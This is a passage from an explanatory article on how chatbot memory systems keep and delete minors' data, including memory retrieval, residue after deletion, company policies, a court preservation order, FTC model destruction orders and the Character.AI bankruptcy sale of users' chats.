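The trace of Robin's chat may disappear anyway when the company replaces the model. Shrishak describes retiring models periodically and training new ones with differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one record can influence the result. The company would delete Robin's chat from storage immediately and remove the old model at the next retirement, which might be months or years away. It would have to train the new model from scratch, not from the old model's weights. This is still more dependable than any of the approximate methods, provided the company never published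 the old model for others to keep.

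## What a chatbot remembers when its user grows up

Replacing an old model with a new one doesn't clear the notes in agent memory. In 2034, Robin could still get an answer based on the 2025 chat from a model that never trained on it. One remark can produce several notes, and deleting the remark doesn't necessarily delete them.

### How a remark becomes a memory

Products differ in the details, but an assistant with long-term memory typically works like this:

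1. The application stores the chat.
2. A language model picks out facts that might be useful later and saves each one as a short note, such as "Robin has self-harmed".
3. The model combines notes into summaries, and may add conclusions of its own, such as "Robin copes badly with pressure".
4. A program converts each note into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and adds it to a search index. Notes about similar things get similar numbers.
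5. When Robin sends a new message, the program converts that message too, finds the notes with the closest numbers, and gives them to the model along with the message.

Because the search goes by meaning, it can turn up an old note that the user never asked for. Suppose Robin, at 24, types "Help me describe a difficulty I overcame" while filling in a job application. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but with two invented numbers each, the program could score Robin's notes by multiplying matching numbers and adding the results:

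Message: (0.60, 0.80)

Note on self-harm (0.80, 0.60): 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.96

Note on a summer job (0.28, 0.96): 0.60 × 0.28 + 0.80 × 0.96 ≈ 0.94

Note on a nut allergy (1.00, 0.00): 0.60 × 1.00 + 0.80 × 0.00 = 0.60

If the application passes on the two best matches, the model reads about the self-harm before it drafts a word of Robin's answer.

*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026), a benchmark for deletion requests, reduces the whole process to reading and writing:

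answer = model(message, recent turns, READ(memory, message))

new memory = WRITE(memory, recent turns, message, answer)

The second line includes the assistant's own answer, so if the assistant brings up the self-harm in 2030, when Robin is 20, it may save a new note about that conversation. The note would contain a fact from Robin's childhood but have a date from adulthood. A rule that removes everything saved before Robin's eighteenth birthday would miss it.

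### What stays behind when the chat goes

Deleting the chat undoes only the first of the five steps. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that ChatGPT keeps saved memories separately, so deleting a chat may leave behind a memory made from it. To remove the information, a user has to delete both the chat and the memory, then check the memory summary, archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps.

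Xu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of residue. Content residue is text that anyone with access can still read, such as the note about self-harm. Behavioural residue affects what the assistant does, for example if it keeps steering Robin away from stressful jobs. Derivational residue lets someone reconstruct the deleted fact from a summary or another leftover. In an audit they describe, researchers deleted only the original records from an assistant that also kept summaries of key facts. The layer of memory that leaked most then had a residue score of 0.20 with Google's Gemma model and 0.22 with GPT-4o-mini. The audit did not test whether deleted facts came back over a longer period, which would matter most to Robin.

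*Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) reports worse results. It tested removing a fact from agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, while they were still at work. Deleting the stored record made no difference, and the fact remained in the agent's answer, summary, plan and cache. In one test environment, 98% of the leaks were in details that the agent passed to other software, so a user who read only the agent's replies could have missed them.

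*Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) points out that an agent can also look up a deleted fact again. ChatGPT's memory can draw on connected apps such as Gmail. If Robin deleted the chat and every note made from it, but had once emailed a school counsellor about the self-harm, the assistant could learn about it from that email.

### Tracing each note to its source

A more reliable approach is to record where each note came from. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) describes a system that stores memory as a graph, with links connecting each chat to the summaries and reflections the system made from it. When a user deletes a chat, the system follows the links and deletes what depends on it. It also adds deleted items to a blocklist so that searches exclude them.

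Some notes depend on more than one chat, so the system counts each note's sources. Suppose "Robin has self-harmed" comes only from chat A, while "Robin had a hard year at 15" comes from both chat A and chat B, which was about exams. Deleting chat A leaves the first note with no sources, so the system removes it, but it keeps the second because chat B is still a source. That is sensible if the second note is as vague as this one, but if it mentions self-harm, the system has kept what Robin wanted deleted. Rewriting that note from chat B alone would be safer.

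Rewriting only what depended on the deleted fact can work as well as starting over. In *Forgetting Without Restarting*, an agent that did this never leaked the fact and ended up in the same state as one that was completely reset. It reprocessed 133 tokens on average, compared with 1,235 for the reset. A cruder method, which deleted the affected items without rebuilding them, also removed the fact, but it deleted some material that would have existed even if the user had never mentioned the fact.

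*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* sets a demanding standard for forgetting. After a request, nobody should be able to retrieve the information from memory or infer it from what remains. The assistant should keep everything else and still be able to learn similar facts later. The last condition would matter if Robin deleted the note about self-harm at 18 and chose to discuss the subject again at 24.

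Tracing works only if the company records the links when it creates the notes. It can start doing so now for people who are still minors. If an adult's old notes have no links, the company would have to search for related notes by meaning, and it could miss some or remove others by mistake.

### What the products do now

ChatGPT can remember things about teenagers. OpenAI says saved memories are on by default wherever the feature is available, except in some regions, but a parent who has linked accounts with a teenager can turn them off. The parent can't read the teenager's chats. If OpenAI's reviewers identify a serious self-harm concern, the company may alert the parent, but the alert describes only the type of concern.

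Google has been more cautious about teenagers. Under-18s cannot use saved information "for now", according to *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, and *Personalized help from Gemini* describes personalisation from past chats as not yet available to them. Parents decide whether children under 13 can use Gemini, and Google advises parents to explain to these children that Gemini is not a friend to tell secrets to.

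Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* says that app stores in some US states now have to verify users' ages, and that Anthropic uses this information to keep minors off Claude. Meta introduced memory for its assistant in early 2025 and lets users delete individual memories.

The companies treat sensitive subjects differently. TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* explains that Claude doesn't save health information to memory unless the user turns on a setting for sensitive topics. Even then, it saves only what the user mentions from that point on, and it never saves criminal history, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. By default, neither Robin's self-harm nor the arrest should end up in Claude's saved memory. But Claude can also search old chats, which a separate setting controls. Google warns that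 Gemini may use sensitive information from past chats to personalise its answers, and OpenAI warns that such information can appear in ChatGPT's memory.

Deletion usually takes up to a month. OpenAI removes a deleted chat from view immediately and schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it has already separated the chat from the user's identity, according to OpenAI's *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT*. It may also keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. If a user turns off ChatGPT's access to past chats, OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT remembered from them for deletion within 30 days but keeps the chats. Anthropic also removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, except where it needs them to enforce its policies or comply with the law.

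Turning off ChatGPT's memory does not clear it. If the user later turns it back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from any chats still in the history. Robin could therefore turn memory off at 16, turn it back on at 24 and find that ChatGPT has made new memories from the old chat.

Of these companies, OpenAI explains most clearly what happens when a user turns 18. The parent's link to the account ends, alerts to the parent stop, and the user takes control of all the settings. But OpenAI mentions no change to ChatGPT's memory, so what it stored about the teenager presumably carries over into the adult account, as the old chats do.

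Neither Google's help page on Gemini activity nor its guide to supervised accounts covers what happens to a teenager's chats or memory at 18. Google keeps saved chats for 18 months by default. If a teenager has chosen to keep a chat history and the memory features become available at 18, Gemini might start to personalise its answers using chats from when the user was 16 or 17.

Claude has no teenage accounts to convert to adult ones. If Robin had opened an account at 15 by claiming to be an adult, Anthropic wouldn't notice when Robin turned 18, because its records would already list Robin as an adult.

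Gemini may be the most convenient chatbot for adults who want to delete their childhood data themselves. Google lets users delete all their activity between two dates, so a 20-year-old can remove their activity from before they turned 18 without proving their age or opening each chat. They have to separately delete any instructions they asked Gemini to save. Google also accepts chats imported from other AI services, so if Robin had copied the old chat from one assistant to another, deleting it from the first would leave the second copy in place.

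### When a court orders a company to keep chats

A court can order a company to keep chats that the user and the company would both have deleted. In May 2025, a US magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that ordinary users had deleted and temporary chats meant to disappear automatically. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they argued that deleted chats might contain evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. The order did not cover ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu versions.

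OpenAI objected that the order to preserve chats overrode its users' privacy choices, but a district judge refused to lift it. The duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, though OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved under the order. It stored this data separately and let only a small legal and security team access it.

If Robin had told ChatGPT about the self-harm in July 2025 and deleted the chat that night, OpenAI would have had to keep a copy because of a newspaper's lawsuit. Robin had nothing to do with the lawsuit, and the chat would have been very unlikely to help the newspaper prove its case. The judge ordered OpenAI to keep everything because nobody could tell in advance which deleted chats would be relevant. Lawsuits over chatbots' conversations with children, such as those against Character.AI, would give a court a more direct reason to order a company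 to keep chats like Robin's.

Few users could have understood this from the product. In an earlier version of that page on deleting chats, OpenAI warned only that "recent legal developments" might affect how long it kept data, and linked to a blog post. OpenAI still allows for such orders. In *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, it promises to delete files from deleted projects within 30 days "unless security or legal obligations require longer retention".

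A preservation order resembles sealing, because the company has to keep the data but doesn't have to let its assistant use it. If OpenAI had kept Robin's chat for the lawyers and blocked it from memory, the chat would have done Robin little harm unless somebody leaked it. A company can promise a teenager that it will stop using a deleted chat immediately, but it can't honestly promise that the chat will be gone by a certain date.

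### Three designs for Robin's eighteenth birthday

A company that wanted to do something about Robin's memories in 2028 could wipe them, ask Robin what to do, or seal them.

| | Wipe at 18 | Ask at 18 | Seal at 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company does | Deletes every note from before the birthday | Lets Robin keep, delete or seal the notes | Keeps the notes but stops the assistant from reading them |
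| If Robin ignores the message | The notes are gone | Depends on the default | The notes stay closed |
| If Robin wants the notes at 24 | Too late, unless Robin saved a copy | Possible if Robin kept or sealed them | Robin can open them |
| If hackers break in at 24 | Nothing to steal, unless copies remain | Depends on what Robin chose | They may get the notes |

Wiping best protects Robin from embarrassment and from profiling, which here means drawing conclusions about Robin's character or health from old remarks. But the chats have to be wiped too, or the assistant at least barred from reading them. Otherwise, it could make the same notes again the next day.

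The usual objection to wiping is that Robin would lose an assistant that knows them. Losing the notes would matter little, because Robin can mention a nut allergy again in a few seconds, and many other details from age 15, such as a favourite band or a hated teacher, will be out of date by 18. The chats are harder to replace, since they may be the closest thing Robin has to a diary. A company could reduce that loss by offering a download before the birthday, but plenty of 18-year-olds would ignore the offer.

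Losing a warning about self-harm would be more serious. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT uses only in rare, high-risk situations. In difficult test scenarios where the danger became clear only across several conversations, updates that included these notes improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases involving harm to others. These are OpenAI's own tests on simulated conversations, so they don't show how many people the notes have protected, but they suggest that an assistant responds better to someone in crisis if it knows about earlier signs.

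This is a good argument for keeping recent warnings, but not old ones. OpenAI keeps safety summaries for only a limited time, separate from ordinary memory. In its evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. Some errors are tolerable in a note that soon expires, but much less so in one kept about Robin for nine years.

A user's 18th birthday can be a risky time to delete everything. Suppose a 17-year-old tells ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts a week before turning 18. OpenAI already stops alerting the parent on the birthday, and a complete wipe would also delete the assistant's safety notes. The user, now an adult, could name a "trusted contact" for OpenAI to notify about a serious suicide risk, but this is optional, and someone in crisis may not do it. A company that wiped everything else at 18 should therefore keep recent safety notes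 until they would normally expire.

Asking Robin respects Robin's judgment, and OpenAI could include the question in the message it already sends about a week before the change to an adult account. However, people often ignore such messages, just as few people in Michigan applied to clear their convictions, so the company would still have to choose wiping or sealing as the default. Robin may also have too little information to choose well. OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT's memory summary leaves out some details, but a full list could remind Robin of the worst week of being 15 on an eighteenth birthday. It would be kinder to ask one question about everything from before 18 and let Robin choose whether to see the details.

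Sealing suits people who can't yet tell what they will want. ChatGPT already has partial versions of it. A "Don't mention this again" option only reduces references to a piece of information and doesn't delete its source. Users can also lock a chat so that ChatGPT doesn't use new messages in it to personalise their other chats, but locking doesn't remove what ChatGPT had already remembered. Separate memory for each project, which Anthropic and OpenAI both offer, comes closer to a real seal. A company could treat a user's childhood as a project that closes at 18.

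Sealed information can still come out if the company blocks only the old notes. In *Forgetting Without Restarting*, controls on where a fact could go kept it out of identifier fields, but it still appeared in ordinary text in 92% to 100% of tests. The leaks stopped when the agent's state was also rebuilt without the fact. For Robin, the company would have to block the old chats and notes, then write a new summary using only what Robin had said as an adult. It would also have to trace later notes to their sources, to catch the one from 2030 that repeats what Robin said at 15.

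Sealed records could also be exposed by a breach, a new owner or a court order. That hardly matters for a nut allergy, but for the self-harm and the arrest, the danger might outweigh any use Robin would have for the notes, especially since Robin can save a private copy of the chats. The best default is probably to seal the chats and delete the sensitive notes made from them, keeping recent safety warnings for a short time and giving Robin a button to erase the rest.

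Users who are already adults need a different arrangement, because the company didn't act when they turned 18 and may not know when that was. The company could let them enter a date and seal or delete everything from before it. This wouldn't require an age check, since a wrong date would affect only what the assistant remembers about that user. But it would help only people who knew that the assistant still had notes from their childhood.

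## Orders to destroy models, and the sale of Character.AI

Wiping or sealing Robin's chats and notes does not change a model already trained on them, and outsiders have no reliable way to check whether a company has made the model unlearn them. A regulator or court can avoid this problem with a model destruction order, which requires a company to delete a whole model built from unlawfully obtained data. Lawyers also call this algorithmic disgorgement, after the older remedy of disgorgement, which makes wrongdoers give up the profits of breaking the law.

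The FTC has imposed these orders on several companies, including some that collected data from children. In November 2026, state attorneys general cited the FTC's orders in the bankruptcy of Character.AI, a chatbot company that was selling its models along with its users' chats.

### What the FTC has ordered

The FTC relies on a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices and on COPPA, the privacy law for children under 13. Neither law mentions models. Companies have mostly accepted destruction orders in settlements, so courts have rarely had to decide how far the FTC's power goes.

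Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. In 2021, in a case unrelated to age, the FTC alleged that the company had told users that face recognition was off unless they turned it on, when it was on by default for most of them. The FTC also alleged that Everalbum had kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, and had used faces from users' pictures to develop software for other businesses. It ordered Everalbum to delete the photos from closed accounts and the models and algorithms it had built with biometric information from the app, as Jones (2026) explains in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*.

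Kurbo, a subsidiary of WW International (formerly Weight Watchers), ran a weight-loss app for users as young as eight. In 2022, the government alleged that Kurbo had collected their data without properly notifying parents or getting their consent. The two companies paid $1.5 million and had to destroy specified children's data, along with any models or algorithms built with personal information that the app had collected from children under 13. A 14-year-old's data would not have triggered the requirement to destroy models, because COPPA doesn't protect teenagers. To get a similar order over teenagers' data, the FTC would probably have to prove deception or unfairness, as it alleged against Everalbum.

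The FTC was gentler with Amazon in the Alexa case, where it did not make the company destroy its existing speech recognition models. The FTC alleged that Amazon had kept children's voice recordings partly because they were valuable for training Alexa to understand children, who speak differently from adults. The 2023 settlement barred Amazon from creating or improving its products, including models, with recordings that people had asked it to delete.

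| Company | Year of settlement | Whose data | Effect on existing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum | 2021 | Users of a photo app | Destroyed |
| WW and Kurbo | 2022 | Children under 13 | Destroyed |
| Amazon (Alexa) | 2023 | Alexa users, including children | Kept |
| Edmodo, an online classroom service | 2023 | Schoolchildren | Destroyed if built from data collected without valid consent |
| Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain | 2023 | Shoppers caught on its face recognition cameras | Destroyed |

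The Rite Aid settlement is a useful precedent for Character.AI because Rite Aid was also bankrupt when the FTC obtained a destruction order against it. The bankruptcy court had to approve the order.

None of these models was a general-purpose chatbot that millions of people talked to every day. Alexa's models came closest, and Amazon kept them. The settlement includes no explanation, but a plausible one is that deleting the models would have made Alexa worse for its other users.

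### Why a missing model is easier to check

The company carries out the deletion itself and confirms it to the FTC in writing. FTC staff can demand records, and a company that breaks an order risks large penalties. But the Everalbum order did not require an outside inspector to observe the deletion.

This is weak supervision, but destruction is much simpler to check than unlearning. After approximate unlearning, an inspector has to search billions of weights for faint traces of somebody's data and may miss them. After destruction, the inspector has to find out whether the company still has the file, a backup or another model made from it, and investigators already know how to ask such questions about ordinary documents.

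Destruction also helps people whom the company can't identify. A company has to find Robin's chat before it can unlearn it, but to comply with a destruction order it only has to know which models were trained on the unlawful data. An adult whose childhood chats were in the training set therefore benefits as much as a child does, without having to prove their age or even know that the model existed.

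An order can still fail if the company has published the weights, because other people will keep their copies. A company could also ask the old model millions of questions before deleting it and train a new model on the answers. The new model could then learn some of what the old one had learned from children's chats, without being trained on the chats themselves. An order that covers models built even partly from the unlawful data arguably covers the new model too, but an inspector would have to know how the company had made it.

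### Whether destruction goes too far

The most obvious objection to destroying the models is that it would harm other people. Character.AI has about 12 million monthly users worldwide, who spend an average of two hours a day on the platform, according to *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). If a court ordered the company to destroy its models at once, adults who had done nothing wrong would lose a service they use heavily, and the company would have less to sell to repay its creditors.

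Destroying a model can also be out of proportion to the offence. Suppose a company trained a model on 10 million chats and had no right to use 10,000 of them. Those chats are 0.1% of the data, but an order covering any model built partly from unlawful data would require the company to destroy the whole model. Bogen and colleagues called destruction an over-broad response to one person's deletion request because of this kind of mismatch.

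The FTC's orders, by contrast, responded to a company unlawfully collecting data from a whole group of people. Jones adds that a company that deletes the chats still keeps the commercial benefit of having used them. If deleting the data were the worst penalty, a company could collect children's data illegally, train on it, delete the files when it got caught and go on selling the model. This is a good argument about deterrence, whether or not the model memorised anything.

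Destroying a model also does less harm if the company can rebuild it. Everalbum's order did not stop it from training new models on data it was entitled to use. A chatbot company that added users' chats only in a later stage of training could go back to the version it saved before that stage. A court could give it several months to switch, which would spare other users a sudden shutdown. Destruction is hardest to justify when the unlawful data is a tiny part of what the model was trained on and the company could replace the model only by starting again. In that case, the Alexa approach of barring future use of the data and imposing a fine may be fairer, although the model would still contain whatever it had learned.

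### How children's chats came up for sale

Character.AI lets people create characters with distinct personalities and chat with them. Former Google researchers founded the company in 2021, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. In 2024, Megan Garcia sued it after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, alleging that a chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. The company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters in 2025, and the parties settled the case in 2026.

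The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as it confirmed in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed legal costs, the struggle to become profitable and investors' worries about lawsuits. He also told the court that 46 states and territories were investigating the company, as reported in KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?*

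Character.AI offered its assets in two parts. Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of Character.AI's technology, without users' chats. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid for most of the rest, including the app, the AI models and the users' accounts. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that Smirks and Pangs was registered the day before Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder. Its backer turned out to be Octave, a New York investment firm.

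The chats come from more than 21 million US accounts, more than 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Users told "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The chats are linked to IP addresses and other details, and to risk scores the company gave to users it flagged, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026). A buyer would therefore get some of the company's conclusions about these users as well as their chats.

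Many users had reason to think that nobody else would read the chats. *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026) describes tests for a consumer group's report in which all five of the most-used therapist and psychiatrist characters told a researcher that the conversation was confidential. The company's privacy policy included the sentence "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", according to *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026). But the Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the policy "ambiguous" because other parts suggested that the company could sell at least some chats.

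The wording matters because US bankruptcy law restricts the sale of customers' personal information if the company's privacy policy prohibited its transfer. A judge can then approve a sale that breaks the policy only after an independent expert, called a consumer privacy ombudsman, is appointed to advise the court. The judge must also find that nobody has shown the sale would break other laws.

Congress added these rules in 2005, after a dispute over children's data. When the online toy shop Toysmart collapsed in 2000, it tried to sell its customer list despite having promised never to share it. The FTC sued, and also accused Toysmart of collecting information from children without their parents' consent. A Disney subsidiary that owned most of Toysmart paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed, which was enough because Toysmart had not trained a chatbot on its customers' data.

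### What the states and the ombudsman did

The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale in November. They argued that state law bars the company from selling chats that users wrote as minors or that contain sensitive data. They also wanted the judge to exclude models trained on such data from the sale, and cited the FTC's destruction orders.

They also objected that the proposed terms left the buyer free to ignore the old privacy policy, refuse deletion requests and resell the chats, according to the Illinois Attorney General. In October, a smaller group of states had set nine conditions for any buyer. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the company's draft contract contained none of them.

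The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed on 16 November includes promises from Character.AI about users' consent, age checks and minors, but these lapse when the sale closes, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. The contract makes the deal depend on a court order that lets the chats move without anyone's further consent, frees the buyer from liability for users' past interactions with the platform, and imposes no duties that the buyer hasn't accepted. Any lasting protection would therefore have to come from the judge, and the buyer could withdraw if it didn't like the terms.

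Lucy Thomson became the privacy ombudsman on 18 November. Her job is to review any sale involving accounts, chats, sensitive information or AI-related assets, including the models. Thomson and the Justice Department's bankruptcy office at first opposed Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder, but withdrew their objections once the company named its backer. What the buyer could do with the data remained undecided.

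Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a package worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, up from an opening bid of $10 million. Judge Brendan Shannon scheduled the sale hearing for 7 and 8 December 2026, and the company expects to complete the sale around 31 December.

### What stays behind and what moves

The company answered some of the criticism on 2 December, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). It said user information would move to the buyer so that people could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, and denied that this was a sale to a "data buyer". It also promised not to transfer under-18 users' accounts, "or their associated data", to Smirks and Pangs.

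If Robin had used Character.AI and given a true date of birth, that concession would keep Robin's chats from being transferred to the buyer, since Robin is only 16 in 2026. But the same announcement lists the AI models among the things the buyer gets. Character.AI says in its training disclosure that it trains on users' interactions, which may contain personal information. Unless the company left every minor's chats out of training, the buyer will get models that learned from children whose accounts are not transferred.

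The Kentucky Attorney General has sued the company and its founders over similar conduct. According to Jones, the suit alleges that the company failed to get verifiable parental consent for children under 13, used minors' emotional disclosures to improve its model, and concealed this. If a court agreed, the case would closely resemble Kurbo's. In a letter to the judge, the Consumer Federation of America also argued that users' chats are built into the company's models and that there is precedent for algorithmic disgorgement. It did not ask for a particular order.

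Nobody has publicly shown that Character.AI's models can reproduce a child's chat, and the models may not have memorised a chat that appeared only once in training. Destroying them is therefore easier to justify as a response to unlawful training, if a court finds that it happened, than as a way to keep children's chats from leaking.

The company's promise also leaves out many people who used the service as minors but are now adults. It covers "under-18 users", while the states objected to the sale of chats that users wrote "when they were minors". Someone who joined at 15 in early 2023 is now an adult, so the company would presumably treat the account as an adult's and transfer all of it, including chats from before they turned 18. This group is growing. Under-18s have been unable to hold open-ended chats since late 2025, so hardly anyone is adding new childhood chats, but more of the people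 who wrote the old ones will turn 18 before the sale is due to close on 31 December 2026.

Children who lied about their age are another gap. Rijo (2026) notes in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* that the 2.1 million figure counts accounts whose users declared they were under 18. It leaves out a 14-year-old who claimed to be 21. That child's chats will probably go to the buyer too, unless the company's age checks caught the lie.

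| Who wrote the chats | What happens to the stored chats | What happens to models trained on them |
|---|---|---|
| A minor with a correctly registered age | They stay with the bankrupt company | The buyer gets them |
| An adult who joined as a minor | They appear to go to the buyer | The buyer gets them |
| A minor registered as an adult | They probably go to the buyer | The buyer gets them |

The company didn't explain what would happen to the chats it keeps. Deleting them quickly would protect children from a breach, but it could also destroy evidence while dozens of states are investigating the company and some families are still suing it. A chat in which a character encouraged a child to self-harm could be the main evidence in that child's case. But a company that has sold its business may soon have nobody left to guard the chats. The judge could have an independent custodian, paid from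 the proceeds of the sale, hold them and let only courts, investigators and the users themselves open them. The custodian could delete them once the cases ended.

The models may also be evidence. Investigators might want to test how a character responded to a child, which would be impossible if the company had destroyed the version the child used. A destruction order could let the custodian keep one locked copy until the investigations finish, as long as nobody could offer it as a product.

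### What each answer would mean for the sale

Supporters of default erasure would extend the company's promise to everything that users wrote before they turned 18, whatever their age now. Character.AI could do this for any account with a true date of birth. Adults who wanted their old conversations could download them before the sale, since the company lets users export their data. Erasure would have to wait until the investigations ended, and it would not change models already trained on the conversations. Supporters would want the company to retrain those models without childhood data or destroy them before anyone bought them.

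Under restricted use, an adult could still open conversations they had at 15, but the buyer could not train on them, use them for advertising or sell them, and would have to delete them on request. This would suit people who have spent years writing stories with a character and don't want to lose that work. It also faces the biggest legal obstacle, because the November contract didn't include the duties it depends on. If the buyer refused them, the judge would have to choose between a sale without protections and a search for another buyer, while the company went on losing millions of dollars a month. Immersive Holdings, the backup bidder, could step in but might refuse the same terms.

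People who see no special duty to forget what was learned about minors would apply the same rules to all 21 million accounts. In this case, that could still give children substantial protection, because the company also told adults that it didn't sell their information, and adults also confided in the therapist characters. The Everalbum order shows that the FTC can demand a model's destruction even when no child is involved. But equal treatment would also let the buyer have the under-18 accounts if the judge decided the privacy policy allowed the sale.

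Company records could make a narrower remedy for the models possible. According to the states' filings, Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it had kept records of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied. Jones wants someone to examine these records before the sale. If they are accurate, the judge could hold back only the models trained on minors' chats. Disney's licence would need the same check, because a model held back from the main sale could still reach Disney under the licence.
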